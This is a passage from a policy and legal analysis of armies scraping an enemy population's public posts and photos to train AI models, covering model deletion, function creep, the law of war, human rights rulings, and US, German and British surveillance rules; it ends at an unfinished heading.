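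Making an agency delete the model as well as the data removes an incentive to collect first and apologise later. But Wilf-Townsend objects that the FTC's wording amounts to a "no bad bytes" rule, under which a company must destroy a model even if only a tiny and useless fraction of its data was unlawful. He wants courts to consider how culpable the developer was, how the hardships compare and whether a narrower remedy would be enough. When he wrote, no court had yet ruled on model deletion.

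In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave the AI company Clarifai nearly three million user photos without telling the users. *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*, in The Next Web, reports that Clarifai, which has held US military contracts, certified in April 2026 that it had deleted the photos and told a member of Congress that it had deleted any models trained on them. The company did not say how long it had used those models, and nobody outside it knows whether other models derived from them survive.

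The FTC polices businesses, so it might hold an army's supplier to the same standard, but not an army that trained its own model. The Dutch ruling shows that an independent body can order a defence ministry to destroy datasets, and a parliament could extend that power to models. Deletion would be difficult to verify, because a model is easy to copy and an army can plead secrecy. The hardship could also be severe in wartime, when soldiers and civilians might die for lack of a translation model.

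Wilf-Townsend's factors lead to different remedies for A's two systems. If A's engineers accidentally included posts from a few closed groups among Model 1's billion posts, a reviewer could reasonably let A run the model until it trained a clean replacement. If A had no approval for Model 2 and built it from photos it had no right to use, the model's value and danger both come from the improper data, and A should destroy the model.

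### When a model finds other uses

Function creep is the gradual use of data or a tool for purposes that nobody approved at the start. Models are especially prone to it because they are expensive to build and cheap to copy. Officials in another department will question paying for their own face matching system when the army already has one.

Clearview AI's software spread from American police forces to Ukraine's military, and military tools also spread to civilian agencies. Privacy International warns that data systems for autonomous weapons extend into policing and border control, and that exemptions for defence and national security leave much of this data ungoverned. Suppliers help these tools spread. Privacy International's *Investigating dual-use technology*, published in October 2026, describes companies that sell military technology in civilian markets and operate across many countries.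 One example is the American firm Anduril, whose Lattice software falls under a US Army contract worth up to $20 billion. The British Army also wants to use it. Lattice connects sensors and weapons and is not known to contain scraped civilian data, but a model like A's could spread in the same way.

Some reuse does good. Aid workers could use Model 1 to talk to refugees from B, and it would be unreasonable to forbid that because the military had paid for the model. A sensible rule would require separate approval for each new purpose. A might then lend Model 1 to a hospital but refuse it to border officials who wanted to guess from an asylum seeker's dialect whether he was lying about his home town.

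Sharing with allies raises a further problem because A loses control of anything it hands over. If A shares Model 2 with an ally that later becomes hostile to B's eastern minority, A will have given that ally the means to find the minority's members. A can forbid onward transfer in a written agreement, but it will have trouble discovering a breach and more trouble punishing one. Overseers can at least check what A has shared. The Dutch body established that the services had given none of the five datasets to foreign partners, which had been one of the campaigners' main worries.

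Data can also be stolen, without any agreement to share it. Skerker warns that the harm to ordinary people is much greater if an agency keeps its data on insecure servers and hackers publish it in searchable form. He suggests that few people worry about messages that sit unread in a foreign archive, but that they would worry if employers, spouses and divorce lawyers could search them for a small fee. Theft can do harm even when the posts were public, because A's copy still holds posts that people have since deleted and may link false names to real ones. B's own security service might buy the data to find people who criticised the war and later deleted their posts. A stolen model can do harm without the data, since anyone who has the weights can largely reproduce what the model does.

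### What records to ask for

In *Bytes and Battles* (2024), a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, Yasmin Afina and Sarah Grand-Clément of the UN's disarmament research institute propose twelve questions for tracing military data. The questions cover who collected the data, why and how; how it was processed, cleaned and stored; whether it has been or will be sold; which laws and ownership rights apply; and whether it has been used to train an AI model. The paper also calls for agreements on data exchange between ministries and companies, standards for disposing of data, and named people responsible for it, such as a chief AI data officer.

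The list suits a purchased dataset very well, and a ministry that could not answer its questions should not be training on the data. It is weaker on what happens later, because none of the twelve questions covers when the holder will delete the data or where the resulting models have gone. Afina and Grand-Clément also leave open who is responsible when several states merge and share their data. A reviewer of A's programme would need to add records on both points.

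| Record | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance log, with the source, date and method for each part of the data | Whether closed groups, hacked files or bought records got in | Whether a broker told the truth about where its records came from |
| Retention dates and deletion certificates | What A promised to delete, when, and who signed for it | Whether copies survive in backups, with contractors or in a model's weights |
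| Training log, linking each dataset to each model | Which models A must retrain or destroy if a dataset proves improper | How much any one person's posts affected a model |
| Memorisation test | That a model can reproduce particular posts | That it can reproduce no others |
| Access log | Who searched for whom, and whether the searches fit the approved purpose | Searches on a copy held elsewhere |
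| Transfer register and limits on transfer | Who received the data or model, and on what terms | What the recipient did with it, or whether somebody stole it |

All these records come from A, so a reviewer needs ways to test them. The reviewer could pick a hundred accounts that A says it has deleted and have an inspector search for them in the live system, the backups and the contractors' copies. Finding any of them would show that the certificate was wrong, but finding none would not prove that A had deleted everything.

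### Country A after the war

If the war ends with a peace treaty, the threat that justified the collection has gone or shrunk, and on Skerker's account people can accept long storage only under grave threat. If the peace is fragile, A could keep some data for a fixed period that only a new approval could extend.

A should by now have deleted the posts used to train Model 1, except any it still needs for a memorisation test. A may keep the model for translation if the test finds no personal details that the model can reproduce, and if A still bans using it to identify people. Transferring the model to a new owner or using it for a new purpose would need separate approval.

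When the war ends, A should delete Model 2 along with the photos, face descriptions and flags, and require its suppliers and allies to do the same. As B's army demobilises, most of the soldiers on the model's list become civilians, so even correct matches become files on private people. If A kept no record, a family whose son died because of a false match could never prove it, so before deleting anything A should give a sealed copy of the flags and the decisions based on them to an independent body, which could open it only to investigate unlawful attacks or trace missing people.

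## What the law of war and human rights law say

The limits on A discussed so far all rest on ethical arguments. A's lawyers will first ask whether any treaty that binds A forbids copying what B's people have posted. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, has few rules on gathering information, and they are permissive. Human rights law is stricter, but states disagree about whether it protects people in other countries.

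### Gathering information about the enemy

Article 24 of the *Regulations Respecting the Laws and Customs of War on Land* (1907), usually called the Hague Regulations, allows armies to use "measures necessary for obtaining information about the enemy and the country". In 1907 "the country" would have covered roads and harvests, and A's lawyers can argue that it now covers the way people in B talk. The word "necessary" suggests a limit, but the article gives no test for what is necessary.

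The Regulations' rules on spies do not affect A's engineers. A spy is someone who looks for information in the zone of operations while acting clandestinely or on false pretences, and an engineer who runs a scraper from an office in A is outside that zone. B may try and punish a spy it catches in the act, but if the spy gets back to his own army and B captures him later, B must treat him as a prisoner of war.

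The strictest rules apply to attacks, which Additional Protocol I of 1977, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions, defines as acts of violence against the adversary. Attacks are the only operations for which commanders must first weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. In *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Biggio and Kastelic (2026) explain that armies must also direct their other operations at military objectives, except for cyber espionage, which they may direct at civilians.

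States disagree about which cyber operations count as attacks. Of the 24 states whose published positions mention the term, Biggio and Kastelic class six as requiring physical harm and twelve as also counting operations that stop a system from working. Copying a post is not an attack on either view, because the post still works afterwards. Michael Schmitt edited the Tallinn Manual, a non-binding guide to the law of cyber operations written by international experts. According to Millett, Schmitt would treat tampering with data as an attack, but not an operation that leaves the data intact. Millett concludes that an army could collect, analyse and republish personal information without triggering the rules on targeting.

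Those rules apply again once A acts on what it has learned. Before attacking a man whom Model 2 has flagged, an officer must do everything feasible to verify that he is not a civilian, and Article 50 of the Protocol requires the officer to treat him as a civilian in case of doubt. Only 31 per cent of the people on the list are soldiers, which leaves a great deal of doubt. The law therefore restricts attacks based on the list but not compiling it. Legal proportionality also covers only deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects, so it excludes the harm to a woman who stops posting out of fear.

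Some kinds of personal information have more protection. According to the Tallinn Manual, a party to a war may not use cyber operations against patients' medical data in ways that would harm their care, even if the operations fall short of an attack. The Geneva Conventions also protect prisoners of war and civilians in enemy hands from public curiosity, which Millett thinks may cover obtaining their pictures as well as publishing them. The legal scholar Mary Ellen O'Connell has suggested extending the protection of medical data to other personal data. Millett doubts that this works, because treaties that single out medical services seem to leave out everything else.

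### The duty of constant care

Article 57(1) of the Protocol requires armies to take "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, not only in attacks. Asaf Lubin, a law professor at Indiana University, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Algorithms of Care* that this duty could serve as a wartime data protection rule until states agree on something better. On his reading, it covers data work meant to advance combat, including work by contractors or civilian agencies. He also reads it as applying in peacetime and as protecting people's privacy and dignity as well as their lives.

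Lubin's best example is the target bank, the file of possible bombing targets that an army compiles before a war. A building listed as a weapons store may since have become a kindergarten, so the duty of constant care requires the army to keep checking its file. European data protection law likewise requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and up to date. Lubin asks why a duty that already covers accuracy shouldn't also cover secure storage and limits on the purposes the data is used for. On that reading, an occupying army that collected a lot of personal data and neglected basic security might breach the duty if a foreseeable leak harmed people.

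Lahmann summarises two proposals for how a commander would apply the rule. Eliza Watt wants limits on where and for how long an army watches people, and on how much data it collects. Leah West thinks commanders should use facial recognition only when it clears up real uncertainty about a target and no less intrusive method would do. Under West's proposal, A could check a suspected artillery officer's face but could not run Model 2 on 20 million people whose status nobody had questioned.

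The legal basis for these limits is shaky. Schmitt, whom Lubin quotes, considers it an open question whether Article 57(1) restates customary law, and finds the article's precise meaning uncertain. Customary law binds every state, including those, such as the United States, that never ratified the Protocol. Lubin replies that the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found that no state seemed to contest the duty. Lahmann objects on different grounds. He argues that the article exists mainly to keep civilians alive, so privacy has to give way whenever the two conflict, and that it is hard to see how data that helps an army verify its targets could ever be excessive.

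Lahmann's objection defeats most attempts to use the article to limit collection during the fighting, but it is weaker against the parts of Lubin's proposal that don't reduce anyone's safety. Securing the database doesn't make a mistaken attack more likely, and correcting wrong entries makes one less likely. A's reviewers could reasonably treat both as legal duties.

The preamble to the 1907 Hague Convention, *Laws and Customs of War on Land*, contains a vaguer safeguard, the Martens clause. The signatories did not want to leave unforeseen cases to the arbitrary judgment of commanders, so the clause keeps people under the protection of "the laws of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience". Nobody in 1907 could have foreseen the copying of a whole population's photo albums. But a lawyer who appeals to the public conscience needs evidence that the public condemns this practice, and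 governments collect open data without much protest.

### Whether data is an "object"

Much of the legal debate about data in war concerns whether data is an "object". Armies may not attack civilian objects, so if a country's tax register is an object, an enemy army may not delete it. If it isn't, the army may be free to delete it as long as the deletion doesn't hurt anyone or break anything physical. *Scenario 12*, from CCDCOE, the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Tallinn, applies this question to an army that corrupts or deletes its enemy's military data, essential civilian records and propaganda.

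Most of the Tallinn Manual's experts decided that data is not an object because, according to CCDCOE's *Military objectives*, they took an object to be something "visible and tangible". Mačák's *Military Objectives 2.0* argues that data is an object and calls the majority's view an emerging orthodoxy. The phrase "visible and tangible" comes from a 1987 Red Cross commentary, and critics say its writers only wanted to distinguish things from aims, because "objective" can mean either. Schmitt (2015) defended the majority in the same journal as Mačák. Treating data as an object does have an awkward result, since deleting one civilian's holiday photo would become an attack on a civilian object.

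The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) avoids that result by concentrating on essential civilian data, such as medical, biometric and bank records. It accepts that the question is unresolved but argues that leaving such records unprotected would create an important gap. *Twenty Years On* (Gisel, Rodenhäuser and Dörmann, 2020), written by lawyers in the ICRC's legal division, also lists the protection of civilian data among the issues on which states and experts disagree.

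Few states have said whether data is an object under the law of war. By the end of 2025, 36 had published positions on international law in cyberspace, but Biggio and Kastelic found only 11 that address the question. Seven think data is an object, Israel and Denmark think it is not, and two want further study. Israel and Denmark still accept that an operation against data can be an attack if it foreseeably harms people or physical things. Costa Rica, which has one of the most protective positions, lists medical, bank, social security and tax data among the civilian records that armies must leave alone.

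The outcome of this dispute would not stop A from copying posts, because the rule forbids attacking civilian objects and copying is not an attack. The outcome would matter if A deleted posts or corrupted B's civilian records. It also affects where A should keep its own database, which B's forces may try to destroy. Biggio and Kastelic give an example in which the building and servers of a data centre that hosts military applications could become military objectives even on the narrow view of data. If A rents space in a commercial data centre that also stores hospital records, it puts those records at risk.

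### Under occupation

A has more duties if its army takes control of part of B. Under the Hague Regulations, territory is occupied once a hostile army has actual authority over it. The occupier must respect family honour and rights, and the laws already in force unless absolutely prevented. If B has a privacy law, A's officers should follow it in the occupied districts, although they had no such duty while scraping from across the border. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 also requires respect for people's honour and customs, but lets the occupier take the security measures that the war makes necessary. A's lawyers would rely on that exception to justify scanning faces at checkpoints.

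Article 44 of the 1907 Hague Regulations forbids an occupier to force inhabitants to give information about their own side's army or its defences. Germany signed the 1907 Convention with a reservation on this article. The Fourth Geneva Convention has a broader ban, on any physical or moral coercion to obtain information. Scraping coerces nobody, but A's soldiers would probably violate the ban if they let people through a checkpoint only after they handed over an unlocked phone, and then added its contents to the training data.

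Face scanning is harder to classify. Privacy International's *On the Applicable Legal Frameworks and Regulatory Gaps* quotes a New York Times report that Israeli soldiers set up checkpoints with face-scanning cameras on major roads that Palestinians were using to flee heavy fighting. A face is not information about an army, so the Hague rule probably doesn't apply. But people fleeing can hardly choose another road, so a court might well find coercion in the broader sense.

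Occupation also strengthens the case for applying human rights law, because the occupier controls the place where people live. The International Court of Justice has held that human rights treaties can bind a state in territory it occupies. Lahmann cites Rohan Talbot's conclusion that Israel's use of facial recognition in the Palestinian territories violates the right to privacy. Lahmann agrees that human rights law has an important role there, but points out that most of the surveillance is more or less directly linked to fighting, which the law of war primarily governs.

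### Copying data and taking property

The law of war has detailed rules about taking civilians' belongings, and some critics want to apply them to data. Privacy International notes, however, that lawyers have not settled whether personal data is property.

The most serious accusation would be pillage. The Lieber Institute's *The Ukraine Conflict, Smart Phones, and the LOAC of Takings* defines pillage as taking movable property for private or personal use, which the law of war forbids at every stage of a conflict. A's army uses the posts for military purposes, so the accusation fails. It would be more plausible if A's officers let a contractor keep the data to build a commercial product. Greulich and Jensen (2020) observe in *Cyber Pillage* that people now use the word for the theft of intellectual property by cyber means, but they find that the law of war still seems to limit pillage to armed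 forces and affiliated groups that take property without consent during a conflict. On that reading, a company that scraped its database before the war, as Clearview AI did, is not guilty of pillage.

The ICRC's *Rule 52. Pillage* treats the ban as one application of the general principle against theft, and a thief normally deprives the owner of something. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), a Liverpool University student got hold of an exam paper before the exam, meaning to read it and put it back, and an English court held that he had not stolen the confidential information on it. The woman in B has lost even less, since her wedding pictures are still on her page and she had already shown them to everyone.

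The rules on requisition are more useful, even if A has requisitioned nothing. An occupying army may demand goods and services from inhabitants only for its own needs, on the authority of the local commander and in proportion to the country's resources. It must pay or give a receipt. It may seize private equipment for transmitting news, but must restore it and settle compensation when peace is made. If A treated data the same way, it would have to state a need, make a named officer responsible, keep a record of what it took and delete its copy after the war. Compensation is the hardest rule to adapt, because nobody has lost anything with an obvious price.

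The Regulations also forbid an occupier from demanding services that involve people in military operations against their own country. A could not make inhabitants of an occupied town record samples of their dialect for Model 1 or label photographs for Model 2. The rule protects the forced translator but not people who wrote their posts freely.

Treating the data as property would also protect the wrong person. If anyone owns the wedding pictures, it is whoever took them, not the brother whom A's army wants to find. Under a pure property rule, his sister could sell the pictures to A without asking him. The right to privacy belongs to the person the information is about, so it fits the problem much better.

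### Whether the right to privacy covers public posts

Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protect privacy. In *Rotaru v Romania* (2000), the European Court of Human Rights held that public information can fall within private life when the authorities systematically collect it and store it in files. The intelligence service had kept a file recording that a man had belonged to a far-right movement as a student, which was true of someone else with the same name. The court reasoned the same way in *Segerstedt-Wiberg v Sweden* (2006), a case about security police files drawn from open sources such as newspapers.

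Edwards and Urquhart, whose analysis Millett reports, infer from these cases that agencies may observe and collect open posts as long as they do not build a detailed dossier on a particular person. They doubt that this distinction still works, because anyone with a search engine can now assemble a structured profile from scattered pages. Model 2 is meant to produce such profiles, so it would clearly interfere with privacy. The text for Model 1 is closer to the loose material the cases seem to allow, provided A removes the names and nobody can search it for individuals.

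### Whether it protects people abroad

In May 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a challenge to the law under which the Federal Intelligence Service (BND) intercepted foreigners' communications abroad in bulk. The challengers included foreign journalists and the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders. The government argued that the constitution's basic rights did not protect foreigners in other countries. The court disagreed, holding that German authorities must respect basic rights wherever they act, and that foreigners abroad can rely on the rights to privacy of telecommunications and freedom of the press.

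The judges found the law unconstitutional but left it in force until the end of 2021 to give parliament time to replace it. They accepted that bulk interception for foreign intelligence could be justified, but required parliament to limit its volume and purposes, protect journalists and lawyers, regulate sharing with other countries' services and set up independent oversight. They also accepted that people abroad may receive different protection from people in Germany.

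A year later the Strasbourg court's Grand Chamber decided *Big Brother Watch v UK*. Campaign groups and journalists had brought the case after Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, revealed the scale of interception by GCHQ. The court held that bulk interception does not in itself violate the Convention. Britain's system did, for three main reasons:

- A government minister, not an independent body, authorised the warrants.
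- Applications for warrants did not specify the categories of search terms that analysts would use.
- Analysts did not need prior internal approval for search terms linked to a particular person, such as an email address.

The court described the intrusion as growing in stages. It is slight when an agency intercepts messages and soon discards most of them. It grows when software applies search terms, and again when analysts read the results and the agency keeps or shares them. By that measure, A's scrape would be among the least intrusive steps and an officer's search for a named man among the most. The court was considering private messages, so using public posts might well be less intrusive at every stage.

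In an earlier surveillance case, Britain had not disputed that the European Convention on Human Rights covered applicants abroad, so the European Court of Human Rights assumed it did. The court had to decide the point in *Wieder and Guarnieri v UK* (2023). Joshua Wieder lived in Florida, and Claudio Guarnieri, an Italian security researcher, lived in Berlin. Both believed that British agencies had intercepted their communications, but a British tribunal refused to examine their complaints because they were outside the country. The court held that the interference with privacy happens where an agency intercepts, searches, examines and uses the messages, which was in Britain. It compared this to searching someone's home while the owner is abroad. It found that Britain had violated both men's right to privacy under Article 8.

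This reasoning fits A's programme closely. If A is one of the Convention's 46 member states and its engineers search the photos at home, people in B who have never been to A could plausibly complain to the court. The ruling also gives A a reason to move its servers to an ally's territory, and the court did not say whether that would make a difference.

### War, and the American view

None of the three rulings concerned an enemy population in wartime. In *Georgia v Russia (II)* (2021), the Strasbourg court held that a state generally has no jurisdiction over people affected by fighting in the active phase of hostilities. Millett reads this exception as limited to physical force, which would leave privacy duties in place for data collection. The court moved further in that direction in 2025, in a case brought by Ukraine and the Netherlands, when it found that people whom Russia attacked across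 Ukraine were within Russia's jurisdiction.

A would still have two good arguments. First, in a war that threatens the life of the nation, a state may suspend some Convention rights, including privacy, as far as the situation strictly requires. Second, in *Hassan v UK* (2014), which concerned a man whom British troops detained in Iraq, the court interpreted the Convention in light of the law of war. A court that followed *Hassan* would probably accept that A may gather information on B, because the Hague Regulations permit it. It could still ask who authorised the search and what happened to the data afterwards.

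The United States has long held that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives foreigners abroad no rights against American surveillance. The Covenant requires a state to respect the rights of everyone "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction", and American governments read this to mean that a person must meet both conditions. The US Constitution also gives foreigners abroad little protection. In *United States v Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, did not apply when American drug agents searched a Mexican suspect's homes in Mexico without a warrant. A president can withdraw any protection that foreigners receive from executive orders.

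The American reading fits the grammar better, but the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, rejects it because that reading would let a state treat people abroad in ways the Covenant forbids at home. The committee developed the view that the Covenant protects anyone within a state's power or effective control in cases such as the kidnapping of a Uruguayan refugee in Buenos Aires by Uruguayan agents. In 2014 it urged the United States to apply the same privacy standards to surveillance regardless of a person's nationality or location.

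The committee's test fits kidnapping better than data scraping, because A's army controls the woman's pictures but not the woman herself. The European Court of Human Rights avoids this problem in *Wieder and Guarnieri* by looking at where the state handles the data. That makes its approach more convincing, but it binds only parties to the European Convention on Human Rights.

### What European Union law leaves out

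The European Union has some of the world's strictest rules on data and AI, but armies can avoid nearly all of them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to activities outside the scope of EU law, such as national security, or to what member states do under the common foreign and security policy. Millett also cites Robin Geiß and Lahmann's finding that governments can use the GDPR's many other exceptions to set aside some or all of it.

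Private suppliers are more restricted than states. In two judgments in October 2020, the EU's Court of Justice held that a national law requiring telecom companies to keep data or hand it over falls under EU law even if its purpose is national security. EU law does not cover what a state does for national security with its own equipment, without imposing duties on companies. A company based in the EU must also follow the GDPR when it processes data about people elsewhere, so it could not freely scrape data about B's population to sell. Privacy International lists Italy, Greece, France, Germany and Austria among the countries whose data protection authorities found Clearview AI's scraping unlawful.

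The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of faces from the internet, a description that closely fits Model 2. But the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a company runs them. If A were an EU member, it could build Model 2 for its army without breaking the Act, but could break it by lending the system to its police.

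Governments defend these exclusions by arguing that each member state is responsible for its own security and that a regulator in another country should not be able to inspect its weapons. This is a reasonable argument about who should supervise an army, but it does not justify having no supervision at all. The exclusions do not require member states to provide any other supervision.

### Where lawful and ethical differ

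The gap between law and ethics is widest if A started the war. The law of war binds both sides equally, so A could invade B to take its land and still gather information lawfully under Article 24, though it would have no just cause for either model. This equal treatment makes sense because few governments admit that their war is unjust, so rules that bound only the aggressor would restrain almost nobody.

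Unlawful collection can also do good that is hard to give up. Ukrainian officials found abducted children using a company's database that several European regulators considered illegal. The breach was a reason to punish the company, but it would be hard to tell the children's parents that officials should not have searched the database.

Biggio and Kastelic point out that under the law of war's principle of humanity, armies may not assume that whatever no specific rule forbids is allowed. One argument for A's reviewers to consider only what is legal is that states have agreed on the Hague Regulations, whereas philosophers still argue about consent and necessity. Another is that a state that adds limits of its own may give its enemy an advantage. These are fair arguments for a captain who has to decide within minutes, but a ministry that spends a year building Model 2 has time to ask more.

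The law of war allows A to copy the posts of B's 20 million adults for both models. If A is a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, it probably also needs a clear legal basis, independent approval and oversight, especially for Model 2. If it isn't, people in B have almost no legal protection until A's forces occupy their town or decide to attack them, and any further protection depends on limits that A sets for itself.

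## Restraints that states and their suppliers observe

Some states limit their own collection, usually because a court or trading partner has pressed them to. How strict the limits are depends mostly on how an agency got the data. Intercepted calls have the most protection, records bought from brokers have less, and public posts have very little, even if an army uses them to single people out. Governments are much stricter when a rival collects data about their people.

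### American limits on interception

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14086* (2022) is probably the fullest promise a major military power has made to foreigners about surveillance. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice had struck down the agreement under which companies sent Europeans' personal data to the United States, largely because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. The order was one of the concessions the United States made to get a new agreement.

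It covers signals intelligence, which agencies get mainly by intercepting communications. Agencies must balance the value of the intelligence against the privacy of everyone affected, "regardless of their nationality". They may keep a foreigner's personal information only if the law would let them keep the same information about an American, and only for as long. They may collect in bulk only if targeted collection cannot reasonably get what they need, and may use the results only against six kinds of threat:

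- terrorism and hostage-taking
- espionage, sabotage and assassination
- weapons of mass destruction
- cyberattacks
- threats to American or allied personnel
- cross-border crime

A separate list of twelve purposes governs signals intelligence in general. The first is understanding foreign governments and armed forces, which is missing from the bulk list. An American agency with a store of B's intercepted calls could not search it merely to learn how B's army is organised, though in a war it could often say it was protecting its own troops. A closed list like the bulk list would rule out a "data advantage" as a reason for collecting.

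The order would hardly affect A's programme, because copying public posts is not signals intelligence. Before intercepting anything, agencies must consider less intrusive sources, including public ones, and use those if they are good enough. This rule is sensible when the choice is between tapping a man's phone and reading his blog, but when the target is a whole population, it makes mass scraping look like the less intrusive option.

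The order may also allow some model training. Until an agency has decided whether to keep someone's personal information, staff may open it for only a few reasons, but these include authorised "testing" and "development". An agency could argue that building a language model is development.

Other gaps would affect people in an enemy country. The US president can add to the list of purposes that permit bulk collection, and can keep an addition secret if publishing it would endanger national security. Foreigners can take a complaint to a special review court only if the attorney general has designated their country, which requires, among other things, that the country protect Americans' data in return. EU members qualify, but a country at war with the United States would not.

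The order was still in force in late 2026. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which checks American intelligence agencies, lists on its *Events and Press* page a July meeting with an EU commissioner about the board's continuing role under the order. The campaign group noyb argues in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* that a ruling on the independence of the Federal Trade Commission has major implications for the transatlantic agreement. Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, reported that officials on both sides told a conference in November that the ruling was no threat.

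There is less evidence about whether analysts obey the order. PCLOB (2025) concluded that agencies had updated their policies and procedures to comply, but that finding is about rules and training. The board has also been a weaker check since January 2025, when it lost its quorum because President Trump dismissed its three Democratic members. Its announcements since then name only one member.

Congress has treated foreigners' privacy as secondary. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let agencies target foreigners abroad through American communications companies without a court order for each target. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the section expired on 12 June 2026, but that surveillance can continue under a one-year approval that a court reportedly gave in March. Once that approval ends, agencies would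 generally need a court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

Foreigners would then be better protected from this kind of surveillance than at any time since 2008, but largely by accident. One reform bill would require a warrant to search the collected data for information about Americans. Two senior senators have suggested that the administration draft an executive order to fill the gap, if necessary. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reported on 20 November that leading Democrats were also pressing for renewal. His headline shows that even critics describe a power aimed at foreigners as domestic spying.

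### Germany rewrites its law

Germany's protection for foreigners is harder to withdraw, because it comes from the Constitutional Court's 2020 ruling on the Federal Intelligence Service (BND). Parliament cannot reverse that ruling with an ordinary law, though it can change the details. A second ruling, in October 2024, set a deadline of the end of 2026 for new rules (Mihr, Jung and Härting, 2026, *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts*, a submission for Reporters Without Borders). The government used the occasion to rewrite the whole law, and the Bundestag passed the result on 13 November 2026 (Hausding, 2026, *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht*). In August, DW's *Unconstitutional?* (2026) gave early 2027 as the expected start date for the new powers.

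The German Federal Government's *Intelligence services legislation to be reformed* describes a bill that would let the BND store the content of communications for up to six months and data about them, such as times and IP addresses, for up to 12 months. The government argues that Germany has fallen behind and that the bill would put it "back on an equal footing with its partners". The bill would also regulate the use of AI for analysis and require an Independent Oversight Council to approve particularly intrusive measures in advance. Marc Henrichmann, who chairs the parliamentary committee overseeing the services, said it was time to trust Germany's own security agencies.

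Peter Schantz, a lawyer and former senior civil servant, reviewed the July draft for a civil liberties group. Schantz (2026), in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf des Gesetzes zur Reform der Nachrichtendienste*, welcomes parts of it, including a ban on economic espionage, but finds that one of its best-sounding limits has no practical effect. The draft cut the share of telecommunications that the BND may monitor from 30 to 15 per cent, but measured that share against the networks' capacity rather than their actual traffic. Even Germany's largest internet exchange normally uses no more than 15 per cent of its capacity. If a cable that could carry 100 messages a second carries 12, the BND could copy them all and stay under the limit.

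His other findings bear more directly on programmes like A's:

- The BND could process publicly accessible data without restriction, which in his view could allow an AI dragnet search of the whole internet.
- The draft's explanatory notes show that the BND buys data from brokers, but no provision regulates this.
- The BND could compare faces and other biometric data with the internet whenever foreign intelligence required it, which is the lowest threshold in the draft, and could use foreign companies to do so.
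- It could pass unfiltered intercepted data to the German armed forces.
- The draft contained almost nothing about the data used to train AI.

The third of these would allow much of what Model 2 does, possibly by hiring a company like Clearview AI. Schantz objects that the BND must not escape its own legal duties by outsourcing. For purchases, he recommends a test from German constitutional law, much like the one suggested for A, of whether the state could lawfully have collected the data itself. He also points out that publicly accessible data is still protected, and that data for sale is not publicly accessible.

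Schantz was assessing the draft, but lawyers kept objecting as the bill went through parliament. Leisegang (2026) reports in *„Ich habe noch nie eine Vorschrift gesehen, die so offensichtlich verfassungswidrig ist“* that experts at an October hearing called it unconstitutional. The title quotes a witness who had never seen a provision so obviously unconstitutional. After the vote, Buchheim and Harnisch (2026) wrote in *Anything goes in der „Zeitenwende“?* that lawmakers had treated a feeling of urgency as a magic formula that freed them from the usual requirements for AI powers.

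The BND already collected data on a huge scale, so some critics exaggerate how much its power is growing. According to Thorsten Wetzling of interface, a Berlin think tank, it was taking in 1.2 trillion internet transactions a day at one exchange in 2020, and may have access to large amounts of purchased data without a sufficient legal mandate. The reform at least puts some existing practices into law, where a court can examine them. But the government mainly compares the BND's powers with those of its partners' agencies, so each state that loosens its rules gives the others a reason to follow.

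### Open and bought data

Britain has a law about datasets like A's. Its intelligence agencies normally need a warrant from a minister, approved by a judge, to keep a bulk personal dataset. The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 created a lighter procedure for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. A judge approves a category of these datasets, and the head of an agency, or an official acting for them, can then authorise individual datasets within it.

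Training AI was one of the reasons, as the agencies had complained that the warrant system was too burdensome for open material and slowed their work on machine learning. The Guardian reported in 2023 that this material included podcasts, academic papers, public records and content from video-sharing platforms. David Anderson, who had reviewed the agencies' bulk powers in 2016, reviewed the proposal and largely supported it. His support was reasonable for much of this material, since it made little sense to ask a minister for a warrant to hold a collection of academic papers.

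The Act is less convincing on posts and photos. To decide whether people have a low expectation of privacy, officials must consider, among other things, how far those people made the data public themselves or agreed to its publication. This factor would exclude many of the faces in A's scraped albums, because wedding guests have usually done neither. But the test doesn't cover how a dataset is used. If a collection of posts from B passed, the agencies could train a dialect model on it and later look up individuals in it without a new kind of authorisation. The regime also covers only MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, so the army could scrape B's posts without following it.

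The British regime is unusual in giving foreigners no less protection than British people, but outsiders cannot check how the intelligence agencies apply it to AI. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, found that the agencies appear to use AI to gather and analyse large amounts of public and private data, almost entirely in secret, and that new British rules on AI often exempt them.

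American policy distinguishes by nationality. A 2016 Pentagon manual on intelligence counts anything the public can buy as publicly available, and its privacy procedures protect "US persons", chiefly citizens and permanent residents. In 2024 the Director of National Intelligence issued a framework for commercially available information. It asks agencies to check where bought data came from, which helps people of any nationality, but its stricter safeguards apply only to data considered "sensitive" because of what it reveals about Americans. A file showing where a million people in another country sleep would not qualify unless it included enough Americans. The framework is a policy, so a later director can change it without Congress.

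Public data is used in military targeting. Project Maven, the Pentagon's main programme for finding targets with AI, produced the Maven Smart System, which Palantir owns and licenses to the American military and its allies. According to Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, the system combines data from military sensors, data brokers and the open web with AI tools that recommend targets, and has facilitated strikes in Iraq, Syria and Iran. They do not say how much the open or purchased data contributed to any strike.

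### What states keep from their rivals

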